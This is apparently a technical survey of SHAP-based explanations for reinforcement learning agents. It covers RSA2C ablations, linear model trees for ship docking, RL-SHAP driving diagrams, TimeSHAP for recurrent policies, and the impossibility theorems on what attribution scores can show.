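*SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2026) presents RSA2C, an algorithm that uses Shapley values during training. The attributions affect how the agent generalizes from one state to another.

RSA2C is an *actor-critic* method. The actor is the policy, and the critics estimate how good states and actions are, which tells the actor how to change. The actor here is not a neural network. It stores a set of past states, and its average action in a new state is a weighted combination of learned outputs attached to them. The more similar a stored state is to the new one, the more it counts. For a new state s and a stored state s_j, the similarity is

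$$\kappa(s, s_j) = \exp\Bigl(-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i w_i\,(s_i - s_{j,i})^2\Bigr)$$

The weight w_i of each feature is its SHAP importance, with a small minimum so that no feature is ignored. Suppose two states differ by 1 in a single feature. If its weight is 2, their similarity is 0.37, and the actor can learn quite different actions for them. If its weight is 0.1, their similarity is 0.95, and what the actor learns in one state also applies in the other.

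The same weights affect the critic that judges individual actions. The critic that estimates the value of states does not use them, because the Shapley values come from its own estimates and an error could otherwise reinforce itself. RSA2C has one version with marginal fill-in and one with conditional fill-in. (The paper's abstract swaps the two, but its equations make clear which is which.)

The Shapley values explain the estimated return, so they are prediction explanations, but the actor needs information about which features matter for choosing an action. In the Tic-Tac-Toe example, all nine squares scored zero even when the agent had to block a line. RSA2C's rule would then give every square the minimum weight, making it hard for the actor to distinguish the positions.

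### What the ablations show

Li and colleagues ran an ablation, which removes one part of a method to see how much it contributes. They compared RSA2C with a version that gives every feature the same weight, a version without the SHAP component, and an older kernel-based actor-critic. They also ran PPO and SAC (soft actor-critic), two standard algorithms that use neural networks. The table shows average returns over 10 runs, with standard deviations.

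| Method | Pendulum | Bipedal walker |
|---|---|---|
| RSA2C, marginal fill-in | −140 ± 26 | 279 ± 7 |
| RSA2C, conditional fill-in | −142 ± 27 | 276 ± 13 |
| Equal weights | −693 ± 335 | 265 ± 30 |
| No SHAP component | −719 ± 69 | 264 ± 17 |
| Older kernel method | −900 ± 285 | 225 ± 48 |
| SAC | −161 ± 41 | 314 ± 2 |
| PPO | −205 ± 85 | 202 ± 34 |

The SHAP weights make a very large difference on Pendulum, where the agent has to swing a pole upright and hold it there, but add only about 5% on the bipedal walker. On a four-legged robot with 105 features, all the kernel-based methods levelled off at 950 to 980, with or without SHAP, while SAC reached about 3,764. Li and colleagues attribute this ceiling to the limits of the kernel representation.

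The Pendulum result shows that unequal weights can help a great deal, but the weights may not need to be Shapley values. Pendulum's three features are the cosine and sine of the angle, which lie between −1 and 1, and the angular velocity, which lies between −8 and 8. If the formula uses these values unscaled, with equal weights of 1, an upright pole and a hanging pole, both at rest, have a similarity of 0.14, while two upright poles with angular velocities of 0 and 4 have a similarity of only 0.0003. A difference in angular velocity would then affect the actor's output far more than whether the pole is up or down.

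By the end of training, the marginal version of RSA2C gave angular velocity the lowest weight of the three features. Part of the gain could therefore come from correcting for the features' different units, which dividing each feature by its standard deviation would also do. The ablations don't include a comparison with rescaled features or with weights based on a simpler measure such as gradients, which would show whether the Shapley values add anything.

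Li and colleagues also credit the SHAP weights with making the agent robust to noisy sensors. On the bipedal walker, SAC's return fell from 314 without added noise to 252 at the highest noise level, while RSA2C with marginal fill-in fell only from 279 to 273. But the version with equal weights also stayed at about 264 to 265, so the robustness on this task seems to come mostly from the kernel-based method rather than from SHAP.

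The attributions take little computation in this setting because the kernel lets RSA2C calculate each coalition's average with a formula instead of running the critic on many substitute states. On the bipedal walker, the marginal version needs about 10% more arithmetic operations per training round than the version without SHAP. The conditional version needs about four times as many, although its rounds take only 7% longer than the marginal version's.

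### Linear model trees for a docking ship

A simplified policy can also produce attributions without Shapley values. *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees* (Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues, 2021) does this for an agent that steers a ship to its berth in a simulation of Trondheim harbour. The agent controls three thrusters through five continuous outputs. Its inputs include the ship's distance from the berth, its heading error, its velocities, and the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle.

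A *linear model tree* divides the possible states into regions using yes-or-no tests on single features, such as whether the ship is more than a certain distance from the berth. Each final region, or leaf, has its own linear formula for each of the five outputs. Gjærum and colleagues fit these formulas to the agent's recorded decisions by least squares. At each step, the algorithm tries a range of thresholds and keeps the split that gives the smallest prediction error. The tree can grow deeper where the agent's behaviour is more complicated, for example close to the berth.

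An earlier version needed ten rounds of collecting data and rebuilding the tree, and ended up with 681 leaves. Gjærum and colleagues improved it by making the algorithm consider features in a set order, starting with position and heading, then obstacles, then velocities. This made the trees more accurate, removed the need for repeated data collection, and reduced the time to build a 50-leaf tree from 171 to 118 seconds. The two best trees had 100 and 312 leaves.

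Even the smaller tree is too large to understand as a whole. Its 100 leaves contain 4,500 coefficients, with eight features and a constant in each formula. But a person can follow a single decision, and the computation is fast enough to run alongside the agent in real time. The tree with 312 leaves needs at most 12 comparisons to find the right formulas, whereas exact marginal Shapley values typically require thousands of runs of the network.

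The network continues to steer the ship, so a poor tree would give wrong explanations without affecting the docking. Gjærum and colleagues therefore treat fidelity as the most important criterion for choosing a tree. They compare the tree's thruster commands with the agent's, along with the resulting forces, the path the ship takes when the tree steers, and the rewards. Their charts for developers shade the gap between the two sets of commands so that developers can easily see when an explanation is unreliable. For a ship's crew, who have less time, they combine the features into four groups: distance to the berth, velocity, obstacles and heading.

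The attributions come from the formula in the active leaf. For feature i, with coefficient w_i and current value x_i, the importance is

$$I_i = \frac{w_i x_i}{\sum_j |w_j x_j|}$$

This differs from a Shapley value because its baseline is always zero. When the ship has exactly the right heading, its heading error is zero, so heading gets no credit, even though the correct heading may be why the thrusters are not turning the ship. SHAP would compare the current heading error with those in the background data and could give it a large score.

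Replacing x_i with its difference from the feature's average would fix this, and the result before the division would be the marginal Shapley value of the leaf's formula. It would still not be the Shapley value of the whole tree, because changing a hidden feature can move the ship into a different leaf with different formulas.

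## What attributions miss when decisions follow one another

A controller makes thousands of decisions in a row, and each one affects what its sensors read next. A SHAP value applies to only one of these decisions. The simplest way to study a whole run is to compute SHAP values at every step and plot them in order.

### The RL-SHAP diagram

Liessner and colleagues applied SHAP to an agent that drives a simulated car on a single-lane road with changing speed limits. The agent chooses a value between −1 (full braking) and 1 (full acceleration). It observes seven features: its velocity, its acceleration in the previous step, the current speed limit, and the value and distance of each of the next two limits, up to 150 metres ahead. Its reward penalizes slow driving, energy use, speeding and abrupt changes in acceleration.

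The RL-SHAP diagram has a separate graph for each feature, which plots the feature's value against the distance travelled. The curve's colour shows the SHAP value, with red where the feature raises the action, blue where it lowers the action and grey where it has little effect.

At 270 metres, for example, the car was travelling at 21.7 metres per second, and the speed limit had recently risen to 33.3. The average action was 0.08. The speed limit added 1.45, the velocity subtracted 0.78 and the previous acceleration added 0.09. The four features for upcoming limits together added the remaining amount, about 0.16, which brought the action to full acceleration.

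The colours along the whole drive showed that low velocities raised the action and high velocities lowered it. At around 300 metres, the curve for the distance to the next limit turned blue and accounted for most of the drop in the action, so the agent was reacting to a lower limit before reaching it. When the car was already accelerating, the previous acceleration also raised the next action, which Liessner and colleagues attribute to the penalty for abrupt changes. An engineer can compare these patterns with what a good driver would do and would spot a fault if, for example, a high velocity made the agent accelerate harder.

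A curve can be grey because the input never varied during the test drive, even if the agent uses that input. Liessner and colleagues conclude from the mostly grey curves for the second upcoming limit that this information seems less important to the agent. However, the test drive never had two changes of limit within 150 metres, so the distance to the second limit stayed at 150 metres and the value of the second limit repeated that of the first. The background data came from the same drive, so replacing the distance with a background value changed nothing, and its score had to be zero however strongly the network responds to it. Only a drive with two limits close together could show whether the agent uses this distance.

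### When a score suddenly jumps

Engelhardt and colleagues found the diagram very clear for this car but harder to apply to agents with several actions. For the swimming robot, they instead plotted the scores themselves over about 70 time steps, with one curve for each of the eight features and each of the two rotors.

For the rotor that depends most on the sideways velocity of the robot's tip, this feature's score falls steeply around step 10 and rises steeply around step 25. The scores have to add up to the difference between the torque and its average, so when the torque jumps, the scores of the most influential features jump too. Engelhardt and colleagues warn against concluding from such jumps that the feature's role has changed.

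Suppose a rotor's torque is +1 whenever the tip moves left and −1 whenever it moves right, with an average of zero. The velocity's score switches from +1 to −1 when the tip starts moving right, but the velocity's role hasn't changed, because it still fully determines the torque by the same rule. If the role had changed, the torque might, for example, have stayed about the same while the credit for it moved from one feature to another.

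### A signal that disappears

A plot of attributions over time still consists of separate explanations, one per step. They can all be correct and still not show why the agent did something.

For example, suppose a car reaches a junction in three steps. Its policy has no memory and observes a signal and the car's lane and position along the road. At step 1 the car is in the middle lane, and the signal shows left or right with equal probability. The car moves into the matching lane. The signal is blank at steps 2 and 3. The car drives on at step 2, and at step 3 it turns left from the left lane or right from the right lane.

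Suppose the signal showed right. To explain the right turn at step 3, we can take background data from the same step of many trips. The position is then always the same and gets a score of zero, which leaves two features:

| Known features | Probability of turning right |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 |
| Only the signal (blank) | 0.5 |
| Only the lane (right) | 1 |
| Both | 1 |

The lane gets an attribution of 0.5 and the signal gets 0, with either marginal or conditional fill-in. These values are correct for step 3, where the policy responds to the lane and the blank signal makes no difference. But the direction of the turn depended on the signal at step 1, and the car would have turned left if that signal had shown left.

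Taking background data from all three steps doesn't fix this. With conditional fill-in, the lane and the position then get about 0.40 each, and the signal gets 0.03. The 0.03 arises because a blank signal rules out step 1, where the car never turns. The signal would get the same score for a left turn after a left signal, so the score doesn't depend on the direction the signal showed.

If the signal instead stayed lit until the junction, conditional fill-in with data from step 3 would split the credit equally between signal and lane. Because the signal caused the car to be in that lane, we could count only the orders in which the signal comes before the lane, which would give the signal the full 0.5. Beechey and colleagues suggest adding this kind of causal knowledge to SVERL in future work. But neither this knowledge nor causal fill-in can help when the signal has gone blank, because the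 observation at step 3 no longer contains the value that mattered.

### Credit does not pass between steps

Explanations of the earlier steps provide some of the missing information. At step 1, a behaviour explanation gives the signal 0.5 for the move into the right lane. Suppose the car earns 1 point for turning the way the signal indicated and nothing otherwise. An outcome explanation at step 1, which hides features only in that state, also gives the signal 0.5. This is because a car that can't see the signal picks a lane at random and earns half a point on average. At step 3, the outcome explanation gives the lane 0.5.

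Each link in the chain therefore has a score at its own step, but no score connects the signal at step 1 with the turn at step 3. Someone who knows the task has to make that connection, which is easy with three steps but much harder with a thousand.

Adding up the outcome scores over the trip doesn't work either, because it counts the same half point twice, once when the car chooses the lane and again when it follows the lane. The signal's 0.5 and the lane's 0.5 total 1, but a car that saw nothing at any step would still earn 0.5 on average, so all the observations together are worth only 0.5.

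Many features are results of the agent's earlier actions. The car is in the right lane because it moved there. In the drive that Liessner and colleagues studied, the velocity of 21.7 metres per second also resulted from earlier actions, and the previous acceleration more or less repeats the agent's last decision. The velocity's score of −0.78 describes its effect on the present action but doesn't explain why the car was going at that speed.

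SHAP explains one decision at a time, and this limitation matters most when something goes wrong. If a car enters a bend too fast and crashes, its last decision may have been to brake as hard as possible, which SHAP attributes mostly to the high velocity. That explanation makes the policy look sensible. The mistake was accelerating several seconds earlier, and only an explanation of that decision would reveal it.

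Outcome explanations change the agent's behaviour in only one state, so they also can't capture failures that build up over many steps, such as the hopper's collapse when it lost any one of its sensors. The version that hides a feature in every state includes such failures, but it doesn't show when the feature was needed. Neither version measures the effect of a ten-step sensor outage, so an engineer would have to simulate the outage to find out.

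The output being explained can also span several steps. For the car at the junction, the characteristic function could be the probability of a right turn at step 3, with the signal either hidden or visible at step 1. That probability is 0.5 without the signal and 1 with it, so SHAP correctly attributes 0.5 to the signal. This requires a simulator and new runs for every earlier step that might have mattered.

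### Policies with memory

Some agents carry information from one step to the next inside the network. Recurrent neural networks do this through a *hidden state*, and according to Saulières they are a common choice when the agent observes only part of its situation. Suppose the car at the junction always stayed in the middle lane and remembered the signal. At step 3, its lane and signal inputs would be the same on every trip, so the turn would depend entirely on the hidden state.

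*TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) describes three ways to apply SHAP to such a network. The first keeps the hidden state fixed and explains only the current input. For the car with a memory, every feature would then get zero, because the remembered signal already determines the turn. The second treats the hidden state as an additional feature. The hidden state would then get all the credit, but its score wouldn't show which earlier input was responsible. The third, which the paper uses, hides parts of the whole input sequence, which would let the signal at step 1 receive the credit.

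This greatly increases the number of players. TimeSHAP can give one score to each feature over the whole sequence, one to each time step, or one to each feature at each step. With d features and l steps, these options have 2^d, 2^l and 2^(dl) coalitions. A robot with eight sensors and a memory of ten steps would have 256, 1,024 and about 10²⁴ coalitions.

Bento and colleagues tested the method on a recurrent network that detects stolen bank accounts from a client's logins, transactions and changes of settings. Half of the sequences had more than 138 events. To reduce the number of coalitions, the method works backwards from the latest event and treats all older events as a single player. Once the joint score of the older events falls below a threshold, it groups them permanently. With the chosen threshold, the median length fell to 14, and the share of sequences short enough for an exact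 calculation rose from 10% to 58%. The scores also varied less between repeated runs, although their standard deviation was still about as large as their mean.

On average, the latest event accounted for 41% of the network's score and earlier events for 59%. In one case, the latest transaction contributed only 0.001, while a change of account settings four events earlier contributed 0.48. An explanation of the latest input alone would have missed the main reason for the alarm. Bento and colleagues also found two features that scored zero in every sequence, and when they checked the raw data, both were constant. Checking the raw data also explains one of the grey curves in the RL-SHAP diagram.

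Unlike an agent's outputs, the fraud detector's outputs don't affect the inputs it receives later in the sequence being explained. TimeSHAP replaces an earlier input and leaves the later ones as recorded. For the original car, which changes lanes and has no memory, it would hide the signal at step 1 but leave the car in the right lane at step 3. The car would still turn right, so the signal would get an attribution of zero. TimeSHAP can therefore find information that an agent carries in its hidden state, but it misses any influence an earlier input had through the environment.

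The grouping step may also help less with agents. If the first input of an episode is the one that matters, the older events keep a high joint score wherever the method divides the sequence, so it can't group any of them to save computation. Two old events with opposite effects could also cancel out, and the method would then group them and hide their individual effects.

A policy acts at every step, whereas Bento and colleagues explained one alarm per sequence. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) adapts TimeSHAP to explain predictions about intensive care patients at each step, using all the inputs up to that point. An agent with memory would need the same kind of explanation, and the number of possible coalitions would grow with every step of the episode.

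### Explaining confidence and risk

An explanation can also address an agent's competence. *IxDRL* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2023) presents a toolkit that measures competence in various ways and identifies the parts of the task that most affect it. According to Engelhardt and colleagues, the toolkit computes measures such as confidence and riskiness from recorded episodes, then uses SHAP to find which features influence each measure, both in general and when the measure changes suddenly.

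Such measures help choose which steps to examine when there are too many explanations to study one by one. They can also reveal effects that an explanation of the average action misses. For example, if confidence depends on how much the agent's actions vary, a feature that affects only this variation could have a large score for confidence.

SHAP needs a function that returns the measure for any combination of features. If a measure exists only for recorded episodes, someone first has to train a model to predict it, and the scores then describe that model. The scores still divide the measure among the current readings, so if a misread signal had earlier sent the car into a dangerous lane, they would attribute a high riskiness at step 3 to the lane.

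### Stories built on scores

People readily use attribution scores to explain why an agent acted as it did. Beechey and colleagues warned in 2023 that such explanations are hypotheses that need testing, and they tested one of their own.

Beechey and colleagues examined two successive positions in Minesweeper. In the second, two unopened squares with mines under them had negative outcome scores, which means that knowing they were unopened lowered the expected return. Beechey and colleagues suspected that this knowledge made the agent more likely to open them. They computed behaviour explanations for opening each square and found that knowing it was unopened did increase the probability of opening it.

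The first position showed that this explanation was incomplete. One of the mined squares again made the agent more likely to open that square, but its outcome score was not negative. The square's unopened state also made the agent more likely to open a different, safe square, which was the best move, and this effect was much larger.

The outcome scores are calculated from the same action probabilities, so the test checks only one part of that calculation. Both sets of scores also depend on how the agent would act with parts of the board hidden. With the whole board in view, the agent opened a safe square both times.

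In the Taxi problem, the same 2023 paper reported that the taxi's x-coordinate contributed less to the return than its y-coordinate before the pick-up. It explained that when the policy has the x-coordinate but not the y-coordinate, the taxi might be in the passenger's square, so the policy might attempt a pick-up in the wrong place and lose 10 points. Adding the y-coordinate removes that risk.

In 2025, Beechey and colleagues corrected this. They had accidentally swapped the two scores, and x actually contributes more than y. They note that the original reasoning was partly right but considered only some of the coalitions. It applies when x is known before y, which happens in half of all orders, while a Shapley value averages over all of them. The reasoning sounded convincing even though the scores were swapped, so a plausible explanation is weak evidence that someone has understood a set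 of scores.

### What a score implies about nearby states

Engineers often want to know what the agent would do if a reading were slightly different. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, without further assumptions, they cannot reliably infer this from SHAP values.

The problem arises even with a single feature, whose score is the current output minus the average output. Suppose two policies observe only the car's velocity. Both apply a push of 0.5 at the current velocity and 0.2 on average, so the velocity's score is 0.3 in each case. But if the car went slightly faster, one policy would push harder and the other would push less. The score is the same for both because it compares the current push with an average over velocities that may be far from the current one.

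The main theorem extends this to many features. For any score and any behaviour near the current reading, some model has both. Suppose someone uses the scores to decide between two possibilities, such as whether the output rises or falls with a feature. Let the *sensitivity* be the probability of recognizing a falling output and the *specificity* the probability of recognizing a rising one, each for the least favourable model. Then

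$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

Tossing a coin achieves a total of 1 without looking at the scores at all.

The theorem requires the scores to add up to the difference between the output and its average. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score must depend only on its own function. The feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and some background data must lie outside the neighbourhood. The class of possible models must also be flexible enough to combine the local behaviour with a different, piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this last condition, but linear models do not.

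Marginal fill-in satisfies the condition on separate functions, but conditional fill-in does not when features depend on each other, because it can credit a feature that the policy ignores. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly cover conditional fill-in. This exception matters little, because with a single feature the two methods give the same score, and the example of the two policies applies to both.

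A worst-case result does not show how often the problem occurs, so Bilodeau and colleagues also examined a very simple family of functions, axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn from a normal distribution. For suitable background data, the sign of the score at x = 1 differed from the sign of the slope in 25% to 50% of cases. They then trained neural networks on standard datasets and varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP predicted whether an increase or a decrease would raise the output about as well as random guessing. On simple tabular data, local methods such as gradients could do better. None of these tests involved control policies, and SHAP would probably make fewer errors on a controller whose output changes almost linearly with its inputs.

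The theorem concerns conclusions drawn from the scores at one input. A plot of many scores against the feature's values contains more information. If the policy has a single feature, the plot reproduces the policy's whole curve, shifted by the average output. When several features interact, the plot only approximates the curve, but the coloured curves in the RL-SHAP diagram are still much better evidence about speed control than the seven scores at 270 metres.

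Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of defining the question precisely and running the model repeatedly. To learn how the car's action at 270 metres depends on its velocity, an engineer could run the policy at 20 slightly different velocities and record the actions. This takes far fewer runs than estimating Shapley values. For questions about later steps, the engineer can rerun the whole episode instead of the policy alone. If the signal at the junction shows left in the rerun, the car turns left. This single comparison shows that the turn depends on the signal, which the scores at step 3 could not show.

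### Whether the scores help people

There is little evidence on whether SHAP values help anyone understand an agent. An early experiment by Štrumbelj and Kononenko concerned ordinary prediction models, and there seems to be no comparable study of SHAP values for control policies. Beechey and colleagues call for user studies based on real uses of the explanations.

The closest evidence comes from a study of other kinds of explanation. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested how well 124 non-experts understood an agent in a simple strategy game. One group saw saliency maps, which highlight what the agent is focusing on. Another saw bars showing how much future reward of each type the agent predicted, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the control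 group. Like SHAP values, saliency maps describe what matters in the current input, and in this study they did not significantly improve understanding unless people also saw the agent's predicted rewards.

In the human study by Qian and colleagues, participants worked out the actions of a decision tree and, in a second task, watched paired clips of a game played by the original policy and by its simplified version. They rated on a five-point scale how much they trusted each agent's decisions. These ratings concern how the agents play, so they do not measure whether SHAP values improve understanding. Checking whether the trust was justified would require comparing the ratings with how often each agent's decisions were good.
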